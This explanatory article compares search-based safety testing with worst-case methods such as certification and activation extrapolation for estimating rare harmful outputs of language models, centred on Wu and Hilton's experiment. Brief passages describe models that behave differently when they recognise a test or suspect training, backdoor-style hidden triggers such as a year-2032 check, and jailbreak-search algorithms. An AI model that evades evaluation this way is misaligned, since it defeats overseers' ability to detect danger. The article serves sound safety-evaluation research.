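# When theoretically motivated safety methods lose to search-based baselines in experiments

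## What does it mean for a safety method to lose to search?

An AI system can behave well in almost every test and still do something dangerous on a rare input. Search-based methods look for concrete inputs on which the system fails. For example, adversarial attacks adjust an input step by step until the system gets it wrong, red-teaming uses people or other models to try to provoke bad behaviour, and fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of random or mutated inputs until something crashes. Worst-case motivated methods are meant for cases where failing inputs exist but nobody can feasibly find them, so they have to rely on something other than examples, such as a mathematical proof or an analysis of the numbers inside a neural network.

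Safety methods motivated by worst cases often do worse than search in experiments, which can look odd. The Alignment Research Center is a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions. The assistant must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. If only a tiny fraction of project descriptions lead to such a suggestion, a red team might exhaust its budget without finding one. The Center therefore wanted to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without first finding an input that causes it.

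*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate such probabilities in small language models, using an unlikely next word as a stand-in for a catastrophe. One method, activation extrapolation, is meant for cases where search can't find an input that causes the event. It fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values and uses the tail to estimate how likely the event is. It lost to importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the event and reweights the results to recover the event's probability under the original input distribution.

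To score the estimates, though, Wu and Hilton needed the true probabilities, which they got by running each model on billions of random inputs. Every event in the test was therefore common enough for brute force to find. The losing method was meant for failures that nobody can find, but it was tested only on failures that could be found. One experiment can't settle whether it lost because the method is weak or because the test didn't suit it. Similar comparisons exist in image classification and software testing, and interpreting any of them takes some care about what each method does and what its results can establish.

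### Sampling, training and proof

The default baseline is random sampling, or Monte Carlo, which draws n inputs from a given distribution, runs the system on each, and counts the failures without steering towards them. The estimated failure rate is the count divided by n. This works well for common failures. But Wu and Hilton point out that once the rate falls far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero, which makes a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ indistinguishable from one of 10⁻²⁰.

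Adversarial training turns search into a repair. Developers search for inputs that cause failures, train the model on them, and repeat. For an image classifier, the attack looks through a set of permitted changes to a picture, typically tiny adjustments to each pixel, for the version that gives the largest error (the "loss"). Training then lowers the loss on that version. The weakness is that an attack may miss the worst version. As Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put it, adversarial training optimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training optimises an upper bound:

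loss at the worst input found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss that the proof allows for

The upper bound comes from over-approximation. One simple technique takes the range of values each pixel may have and pushes those ranges through the network layer by layer. The result is a box that contains every output the network could produce from those values, along with many it could not. If even the least favourable point in the box gives the right label, no permitted change can alter the label. This argument is a certificate, which is a proof that no input in a stated set causes the failure.

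Methods also differ in how much access to the system they require. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as only the ability to choose inputs and observe outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights, its internal activations and its gradients, which show how a small change in any input would change the output. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing output probabilities but no weights.

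The distinction between search and worst-case motivated methods corresponds poorly to the distinction between black-box and white-box access. On image models, the strongest attacks follow the gradient, and Casper and colleagues describe them as much more effective than unguided black-box search. Gradients are harder to use on text because words cannot be changed by small amounts. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe gradient-guided search over text as close to random search, and note that human experts often find the best attacks. Even so, both of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods use gradients. An attacker can also compute an attack on an open model and then use it on a closed one.

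Some theoretically motivated methods also work without access to a model's internals. Randomised smoothing, a certification technique, only runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and counts how often it predicts each class. Access to internals is therefore a poor way to tell the two kinds of method apart. A better test is whether a method must obtain a failing input in order to work.

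### What a result can establish

An observed failure is the easiest evidence to interpret. If the engineering assistant proposes a doomsday device, and does so again when someone repeats the input, we know that it can fail in this way, but not how often it would.

A failed search is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Casper and colleagues observe that a finite number of black-box queries gives no guarantee without further assumptions, and inferring safety from failed attacks has gone badly wrong for image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on an effect that made the gradient useless as a guide. Standard attacks missed inputs that still caused failures, but attacks that worked around the broken gradient could find them. In *On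 Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise researchers to try a new attack on intentionally broken models first, to check that it can find anything at all.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts numbers on the problem. Let q₁ be the probability that a search succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one (which may still misbehave if someone pushes hard enough). A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

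(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If a search reports a failure with probability q₁ = 0.9 when the model is unsafe and q₀ = 0.1 when it is safe, one clean run cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If both probabilities are 0.9, a clean run leaves the odds unchanged, even though the search is just as likely to catch an unsafe model. These values are Kaur's and are illustrative. To measure q₁ for a real search, a laboratory needs a positive control, meaning a model that it knows to have the flaw. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Even a measured rate can be too high for a model that recognises the test and behaves differently during it, because that model is harder to catch than the control.

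This matters for decisions that developers already make. For example, Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) claiming that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the safety case for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests without arguing that such tests could be enough to show that a danger is absent.

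A certificate does show that no successful attack exists within the cases it covers, however good the search, but it usually covers a narrow set of cases. The proofs for image classifiers typically concern particular pictures and small changes to them, and Carlini and colleagues stress that they establish nothing about any other picture. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, add that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image. They also point out that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may be wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every picture the same label would qualify for a certificate on every picture.

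Language models pose a more basic difficulty because almost any text might set off harmful behaviour, so Rando and colleagues see no natural boundary around the inputs that a proof should cover. A missing certificate also does not show that a failure exists. Exact verification of a neural network is NP-hard, and in practice the computation time can grow explosively with the network's size, so verifiers often approximate and may fail to certify a robust network.

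### The arithmetic of an empty sample

Random sampling has one advantage over cleverer searches: the value of an empty result is easy to compute. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many were claiming that their operations had no complications. Kaur applies it to AI tests. One widely used benchmark has 520 prompts, and even if none of them produces a harmful answer, the harm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 174.

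Wu and Hilton allowed each of their methods 65,536 runs of the model. With no failures in that many random draws, the bound on the failure rate is 3/65,536, or roughly 1 in 22,000. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs would pass the same test slightly more than half the time.

The bound also assumes independent draws, but test prompts often come in families written from one template. Under the standard correction, which Kaur gives, a test made up of 25-prompt families with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each has an effective sample size of only about 29% of its nominal size. With this rough correction, 65,536 clean runs would support a bound closer to 1 in 6,400.

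Whether 1 in 22,000 is good enough depends on how often the system runs. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure probability. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to language models in deployment. Over a billion queries, a rate of 1 in 22,000 means about 46,000 failures. A developer might accept that for mild rudeness. For an action that must not happen even once, the bound would need to be far lower, and getting it down to one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion.

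Running more tests does not help if the inputs change after testing. The 3/n bound holds for the distribution that the testers sampled from, and Kaur shows with a simple construction that it need not hold for any other. If all the failures lie in a region that test inputs almost never enter and real inputs almost always enter, the test finds no failures but the deployed system fails nearly every time. Real cases are less extreme, though a user who writes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, is deliberately aiming for such a region. The Alignment Research Center notes that the same problem can arise in two other ways. Ordinary users may enter inputs that the red team never considered, and a capable system may avoid misbehaving whenever it suspects that it is in training.

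One response is to widen the test distribution until it gives at least a tiny probability to every input that might plausibly come up. Catastrophic inputs could then appear, but with a probability of perhaps one in a trillion, which is too rare for random sampling to find them and possibly too rare for search. Worst-case motivated methods are supposed to address this problem, which is a reason to want them but not evidence that they work. The Center concedes that there may be inputs the system can anticipate but the testers cannot produce, and testing will miss any that the distribution leaves out.

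### Three ways of losing

"Losing to search" can mean several things, and they don't all deserve the same reaction.

Activation extrapolation lost on accuracy at equal compute. In this kind of test, two methods estimate the same quantity with the same compute budget, and experimenters score both against a ground-truth value that usually comes from a far larger budget. Such a loss is evidence about the events tested, and may or may not extend to rarer ones. The results are also mixed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a calculation from a network's weights beat random sampling on wide networks with random weights. However, the calculation estimated an average output, which is easier to sample than a rare failure, and it was compared with plain sampling without search.

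A method can also lose because it makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Melis and colleagues describe the usual tradeoff, in which training purely for certificates produces networks that are easier to verify but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, and in the comparison with the largest gap, the robust models were on average 29.47 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. Some of that gap reflects differences in network design, but a substantial one remained when the designs matched. In return for the lost accuracy, certified training guarantees a minimum level of performance within the stated set, while adversarial training gives only an estimate that a stronger attack may later lower. How much either is worth depends on the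 use. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are improbable and mistakes do little harm, even a small loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable.

The remaining way a safety method can lose is by finding fewer failures than search does. This is the natural score in software testing, where engineers can run a fuzzer and a verification tool on the same programs and count the bugs each one finds. The count is a fair measure of bug-finding but suits proof poorly, because a tool that proves a program free of some class of error has found no bugs and so scores the same as a tool that did nothing. Some experimenters plant the bugs themselves, which at least lets them count the bugs each tool misses.

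## Why did search win at estimating rare language model outputs?

In October 2024, Wu and Hilton published the experiment in which activation extrapolation lost to search, and they presented it at ICLR the following year. They formalized the problem of estimating rare language model outputs and built test cases that other researchers still use. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran the same methods on the same kind of test cases, with a different scoring rule and a bug fixed in the extrapolation code. Extrapolation then beat both search methods on average, which calls the original ranking into question. The original experiment is still the best place to see how each method works and why the conditions suited search.

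### The set-up

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. Chatbots usually choose among the high-scoring tokens partly at random, but Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness in the experiment came from the inputs. The rare event was that one particular token, such as "tree", had the highest logit.

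The models were three small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, trained on web pages and computer code. In each of the eight input distributions, every token is drawn independently of the others, so most inputs look like strings of unrelated words.

| Distribution | Length in tokens | What the inputs contain |
|---|---|---|
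| hex | 33 | Random hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word fragments, common in program code |
| colon | 34 | Fragments of Python code, always ending in a colon |
| if | 34 | Fragments of Python code, always starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation in random order |
| spanish | 25 | Fragments of Spanish text in random order |
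| icl | 29 | A pattern like "A for American R for Return", with the last word missing |

Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counting the outputs. For each of the three models and eight distributions, they picked 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which gave 6,144 test cases. The estimates are least precise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, and Parulekar and Liu calculate that its "true" probability has a standard error of about 48%. The error is negligible at 10⁻⁵, where a token turns up about 43,000 times.

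The methods under test had only 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that many calls, random sampling would find the most common targets about half the time, and a one-in-a-billion target about once in 15,000 such attempts. To avoid tuning the methods to the test, Wu and Hilton developed them on four of the distributions and ran them on the other four only after finalizing them. The results were qualitatively the same on both sets.

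### Importance sampling, with numbers

Write p(x) for the probability of input x under the original distribution, and let 1[M(x) = t] equal 1 if the model outputs the target token t on that input and 0 if it does not. The probability we want is a sum over all possible inputs:

P = Σ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t]

Now take any other distribution q that gives at least some probability to every input on which the model outputs t. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

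P = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · 1[M(x) = t]

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, so we can estimate it by sampling from q, under which the event may be common. We count each hit as p(x)/q(x) and each miss as zero, then take the mean. The estimate is correct on average for any such q, but a badly chosen q makes individual estimates very unreliable.

For example, suppose an input is two words, each drawn evenly from a list of 1,000, and the model outputs "tree" only on "tall green". The true probability of "tree" is one in a million. Let the sampling distribution q pick "tall" half the time in the first position and "green" half the time in the second, with the other 999 words sharing the remaining half. The model now outputs "tree" in a quarter of draws, and each hit has the weight 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.25 = 4 × 10⁻⁶. A hundred draws give about 25 hits, so the estimate is about 25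 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability. The typical error is about 17%, and random sampling would need around 33 million draws to match it.

Now suppose that "old oak" also produces "tree", but whoever designed q didn't know that. The true probability is two in a million. Under q, "old oak" comes up about once in four million draws, with a weight of about 4. Nearly every set of 100 draws will miss it and give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true value. About one set in 40,000 will include it and give an estimate of 4%, which is far too high. The average over all possible sets is still correct, but nobody runs enough sets to rely on that.

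In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the project, Hilton (2025) described this trade-off. The ideal q evenly raises the probability of all the inputs that cause the event. An attacker can stop after finding one input that works, but an estimate will be too low if the search concentrates on one small group of such inputs and misses the rest.

### Two ways to steer the inputs

Wu and Hilton built q in two ways, and both rely on the gradient of the target token's logit. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions in the input independent but changes the odds of each token at each position:

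qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ) / T)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to one. The score sᵢ(xᵢ) is a gradient-based estimate of how much token xᵢ in position i raises the target's logit, averaged over many inputs. The constant T sets how strongly the method favors high-scoring tokens. If T is 1 and one token scores 2 points more than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4.

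The scores are averages over inputs drawn from q, but q depends on the scores, so ITGIS updates both iteratively. It starts with every score at zero, which makes q the original distribution. It then repeatedly draws a batch of inputs from q, computes the gradients and updates the scores, which changes q for the next batch. The scores are running averages that give recent batches more weight. Each batch also yields an importance sampling estimate, and the final estimate is the mean of these.

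ITGIS adds up a separate contribution from each position, so it can't represent combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that produces a high target logit only when the last two input tokens are the same. No token helps on its own in that case, so changing token probabilities one position at a time will mostly miss the pattern.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) deals with combinations by scoring the whole input with the logit Mₜ(x) that the model actually gives the target:

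q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x) / T)

Sampling directly from this distribution would require running the model on every possible input to compute the rescaling constant. Instead, MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step, it picks a random position, computes the gradient there and proposes a replacement token, favouring tokens that are common in the original distribution and promising according to the gradient. It then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on the ratio of q at the new input to q at the old one, corrected for the bias in the proposals. The unknown constant cancels in this ratio. After a warm-up period, the walk visits inputs in proportion to their probability under q.

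The constant Z reappears in the weights, since p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−Mₜ(x)/T). But the average of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over inputs drawn from q is 1/Z, so the same walk can also be used to estimate Z. Wu (2025) covers the experiment in more detail in an undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, and attributes most of the error to other steps.

MHIS proposes replacements using a rule adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that attackers use to find jailbreaks. It is essentially that attack plus the calculations needed to turn the successful inputs it finds into a probability estimate. Wu notes that the same conversion works for any red-teaming method, as long as the ratio p(x)/q(x) can be computed.

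### Getting an estimate without a hit

A search that never hits the target gives an estimate of zero. The extrapolation methods don't need a hit. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) was the more successful of them.

In these models, a fixed linear function turns the final activation vector, a list of 512 numbers, into the logits, so this vector alone determines whether the model outputs the target. QLD runs the model on n random inputs and records the n vectors. It then "whitens" them by shifting and rescaling them until they have the same spread in every direction. Next, it finds the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, this would be the most likely activation that produces the target.

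QLD splits each recorded vector into a part *a*, which lies along that direction, and the remainder *b*. Whitening makes *a* and *b* uncorrelated. QLD makes the stronger assumption that they are independent, so that any *a* could have occurred with any *b*. It therefore combines every *a* with every *b*, which turns n real vectors into n² synthetic ones. Its estimate is the share of synthetic vectors that would produce the target.

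With 65,536 model runs, n² is about 4.3 billion, which is exactly the number of inputs Wu and Hilton used for the true probabilities. The smallest estimate above zero is one in 4.3 billion, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the probability of the rarest target. Checking every pair would be slow, but for any given *b*, the values of *a* that make the target win form a single interval. The program sorts the *a* values once, then looks up how many fall inside the interval for each *b*. Most of the computing therefore goes into the original model runs.

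For example, suppose the model outputs the target when *a* is unusually large and *b* is favourable, and each happens independently in one input out of 10,000. Both then happen together once in 100 million inputs. Among 65,536 real inputs, we expect six or seven with a large *a*, six or seven with a favourable *b*, and almost certainly none with both. Pairing every *a* with every *b* gives about 4.3 billion synthetic combinations, of which about 43 produce the target. That is a rate of 10⁻⁸, the correct probability.

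If, in the example, one input in ten had a large enough *a* but only one in ten million had a favourable *b*, the joint probability would still be 10⁻⁸, but the sample would probably contain no favourable *b* and the estimate would be zero. QLD needs a large enough *a* and a favourable *b* to be about equally rare, which is one reason for choosing the direction carefully. It also needs *a* and *b* to be close to independent, which they may not be even if they are uncorrelated. If large values of *a* tend to come with unfavourable values of *b*, QLD counts combinations that rarely or never occur and its estimate is too high.

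Hilton admitted that the method looks a little ad hoc. The team first modelled the logits as Gaussian, but found that the bulk of the distribution did not predict its tails well. Most of the benefit came from splitting the vectors in two, so they kept that part. Splitting n vectors into k pieces each would give nᵏ synthetic samples, but the sorting shortcut works only with two pieces, one of which is a single direction.

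Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a much simpler baseline. For each random input, it records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit. It then fits a Gaussian to these gaps and calculates how often the gap would close. (Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted formula with constants fitted to the data.) These estimates are extremely sensitive to the fit. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, closing the gap takes a five-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the standard deviation is 1.8, the probability is about 20 times lower.

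### The ranking

Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, then scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. ITGIS and MHIS both beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD did barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen constant, which is about the best random sampling could do at this budget. The results were qualitatively the same when scored by squared error on a logarithmic scale.

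These are averages, and results varied a good deal between input distributions. MHIS did especially well on hex and icl, while ITGIS was far better on spanish. Hilton attributed the variation to some distributions being much harder than others.

ITGIS was the better search method on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal under their scoring rule, without the fitted correction. Under the version that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, the average loss of ITGIS was about half that of MHIS with one layer (225 against 456), almost the same with two (443 against 453) and nearly double with four (707 against 380). *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the project, offers a plausible explanation. Larger models are harder to approximate as a sum of separate contributions from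 each token, and more of their behaviour depends on how tokens interact.

### Why these targets suited search

The targets were ordinary tokens picked at random, and nobody had tried to hide the inputs that produce them. The target's logit can show whether a search is getting closer before it succeeds. If a change to the input moves "tree" from three points behind the leading token to two, the output is still a miss, but the search has made progress. Such changes usually exist because a model trained to predict text has learned which contexts make "tree" more likely. ITGIS assumes that each input token contributes separately, so its success on the smallest models suggests that these changes were easy to find.

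A hidden trigger might not give search any partial progress to build on. If a model behaves normally until a whole secret phrase is present, getting half of the phrase right may not change the output at all. ARC gives the more extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, where finding an input for a chosen output is infeasible but estimating that output's probability is easy. Nothing in the experiment resembled either case. ARC also acknowledges that the targets were unlike real catastrophes, since a developer worried about a single token could just block it. Harmful behaviour is more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions.

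The input distributions also helped search. Importance sampling requires p(x), the exact probability of each input it tries. With independent tokens, this is a product of known numbers, but nobody has such a formula for the prompts that people actually write. The distribution could instead be defined as the output of another language model, but the search methods would then need adapting. QLD needs only samples, so it would work on realistic prompts without changes.

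Comparing the methods at an equal number of model calls also hides a difference in running time. QLD's random inputs don't depend on the target, so one set of runs can be used for all 256 tokens, while ITGIS and MHIS must start a new search for each. When Parulekar and Liu timed the methods on the two-layer model, QLD took a median of 1.3 seconds per token after the shared runs were done, compared with 72 seconds for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS. The difference matters little for a single event, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to check thousands.

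### How good were the competitors?

QLD is a weak representative of methods that use a model's internals, because it reads only the final activation vector. When an audience member at Hilton's talk asked how the method was white-box at all, Hilton replied that the team hoped to find methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers. Wu calls activation extrapolation a hybrid, because it learns the distribution of activations from samples and then calculates a probability from it. A purely deductive method would work out that distribution from the weights, one layer at a time.

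During the exploratory phase, the team tried something close to the better-motivated version, using methods that carry the mean and covariance of the activations forward through the network. These did poorly because the real activations were far from Gaussian, especially for input distributions with few possible values. The method closest to the theory therefore did not reach the final comparison, and the one that did owed much of its success to a practical shortcut. Wu's thesis describes the baselines that QLD beat as "quite weak".

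The search methods were not the strongest available either. Hilton said the team had put a lot of effort into them, but ARC describes them as relatively simple and names two alternatives. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo builds many sequences token by token and decides which to keep using a learned forecast of how each will turn out. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which researchers had already applied to image models, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps that each succeed one time in ten. ARC thinks more advanced samplers might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, but the team didn't implement them because it was more interested in extrapolation. The experiment may therefore have understated how large a lead search could have had in 2024.

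Samplers have improved since then. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to a fixed prompt. The method keeps a population of half-written responses and periodically groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies responses in thinly populated groups, including the promising ones, and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimates remain correct on average however the responses are grouped, and they were more efficient than random sampling. The method uses the model's internal activations to judge which responses are promising, so reading internals can help a search as well as replace one. The task differs from Wu and Hilton's because the randomness is in the response and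 not in the prompt, so we can't use the results to judge how much ITGIS and MHIS fell short.

### Why the losing method still interested its inventors

Wu and Hilton had a reason to continue with extrapolation regardless of its accuracy in this test. Someone who can estimate the probability of a catastrophe could also train the model to lower that estimate. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, ordinary gradient descent will do this. The effect of that training depends on where the estimate comes from.

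An importance sampling estimate is a weighted count of the sampled inputs that cause the event. To lower the estimate, a developer has to find inputs that cause the event and change the model's behaviour on them. This is essentially adversarial training with each input weighted by how common it is, and it has the same weakness. If the search finds no such inputs, the estimate is already zero and there is nothing to train on.

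QLD can give an estimate above zero even if no sampled input caused the event, because it counts combinations of *a* and *b* that never occurred together. Training against this estimate would make those combinations less likely to produce the catastrophe, even though nobody has found a text that leads to them. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until its input passes a set of checks that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to forge newspapers that pass every check, because they get the president's name or some other detail wrong. But if they randomise those details, they might see three neurons that each check one detail, and infer from the model's structure that something bad would happen if all three fired at once. They could then select against models with that structure without writing a convincing forgery.

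QLD can't do this because it uses only the last layer and has no way to identify a check made in an earlier one. Wu and Hilton also didn't train a model against any of their estimates. That would be a harder test than the one QLD lost, because gradient descent could lower QLD's estimate by changing how *a* and *b* depend on each other, without changing the true probability. An estimator that is accurate for an ordinary model might not be accurate for one trained to lower its estimate.

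ARC points to latent adversarial training as an existing way to train a model without finding inputs that make it fail. Developers alter the model's activations directly until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the alteration. ARC interprets this as sampling from a crude model of the activations, roughly the observed ones plus Gaussian noise. A better model of the activations might concentrate the training on states that real inputs could produce. In his October 2025 talk, Hilton said that ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect methods that use a model's internals to beat search eventually, and that it had gone back to networks simpler than a one-layer transformer to look for such methods.

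## Does the ranking survive a different scoring rule?

Wu and Hilton ranked search above QLD, while Parulekar and Liu ranked it below QLD, but the two teams scored the estimates differently. The disagreement could therefore come from the scoring rule, how each team prepared its estimates for scoring, or the estimates themselves.

### Scoring a guess about a rare event

The true probabilities in the benchmark run from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, which rules out ordinary squared error. Estimating 10⁻⁶ for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ is a hundredfold mistake, but its squared error is about the same as that of a 10% mistake on an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The average would depend almost entirely on the most common targets. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. If p is the true probability and q now stands for the estimate, the loss is

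p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The Itakura–Saito loss is zero for a perfect estimate. It is also a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the lowest expected loss by reporting their honest expectation. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event's probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. The average is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and reporting it gives the lowest expected Itakura–Saito loss. Squared error on a logarithmic scale isn't proper, and reporting 10⁻⁷, the midpoint on that scale, gives the lowest expected loss. Over a billion queries, that report implies 100 failures, but the forecaster expects about 500.

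The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates by the same factor. For an estimate ten times too low, p/q is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. For an estimate ten times too high, p/q is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. The gap widens for larger errors. The loss is 992 for an estimate a thousand times too low, but only 5.91 for one a thousand times too high, which is still less than the loss for an estimate ten times too low.

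### The trouble with zero

When a search finds nothing and returns zero, p/q is infinite, and a single such estimate makes a method's average loss infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by passing each method's raw estimates x through a fitted curve before scoring them:

corrected estimate = axᶜ + b

The constant b replaces every zero with a small positive number. The other two constants can remove a steady bias, including one that grows as events get rarer. For each method and input distribution, Wu and Hilton chose the constants that gave the lowest loss. They corrected each token's estimate using a curve fitted to all the other tokens, so a token's own true probability never influenced its correction.

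The fit still needs the true probabilities of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have these in practice, because the estimators are supposed to find them.

The correction also limits how high a method's loss can be. If a method returned zero for every token, the curve would replace every estimate with the constant b. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across the benchmark's range, the best constant is about 10⁻⁶, with an average loss of about 2.4. Without a correction, a method whose estimates were all exactly ten times too low would have a loss of 6.70, even though it ranked every token correctly.

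Other researchers have run into similar problems. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compare ways of sampling a model's rare responses. Their measure of coverage becomes infinite if a sampler can never produce one of the responses it should, so they cap how much any single response can add to the score. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that a limited number of runs may miss the rare, very large errors that dominate an average, so they report how many orders of magnitude the error stays within in 95% of repeated runs.

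### A loss with adjustable costs

Parulekar and Liu's replacement is the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which adds up a cost over all the probabilities t that lie between the truth and the estimate:

loss = p^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = q

The parameter α sets how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. If ε and γ are both zero, tenfold errors cost the following:

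| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 |

When α is 2, the scoring rule is the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for comparing methods and between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

The small constant ε makes the penalty for an estimate of zero large but finite, so the estimates need no correction before scoring. The parameter γ controls how much extra weight rarer events get. At γ = 1, an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much. The results below use γ = 0, which weights rare and common events about equally.

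### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu also added a new competitor based on adaptive multilevel splitting, one of the stronger samplers that the Alignment Research Center had named but not tried. The method needs a score that shows how close an input is to causing the failure. It then works as follows:

1. Draw a population of random inputs and score each one.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the population reaches, such as half, and record that share.
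3. Discard the inputs below the threshold and copy the survivors until the population is back to its original size.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps that keep it typical of the original distribution, and reject any step that takes it below the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher threshold until the threshold reaches the failure itself, then multiply all the recorded shares.

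Without step 4, the population would soon consist of copies of a few lucky inputs.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) had already used splitting on image classifiers and on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification showed that 172 of the collision network's 500 properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, but random sampling found none for eight of the properties with the rarest violations, even after ten billion samples. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for random sampling.

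If no violation exists, the thresholds keep rising but never reach failure, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and return zero. They warn that the method may be unsuitable against an adversary, who needs only one counterexample and may find it in a region too small for splitting to reach.

Splitting also depends on having a useful score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to prompts by moving through increasingly severe levels of behaviour. But Yang and colleagues point out that many failures are naturally yes-or-no events, such as an agent deleting important data, and a yes-or-no score has no intermediate thresholds. The ideal score would be the probability that the failure will occur, given the output so far. But before the model has produced any output, that score is the same probability they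 want to estimate.

### Splitting among activations

The single-token events in this benchmark have a ready-made score, the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the failure occurs when this score reaches zero. Step 4 is harder because words can't change by small amounts. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by moving through activations instead of texts, a method they call Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS).

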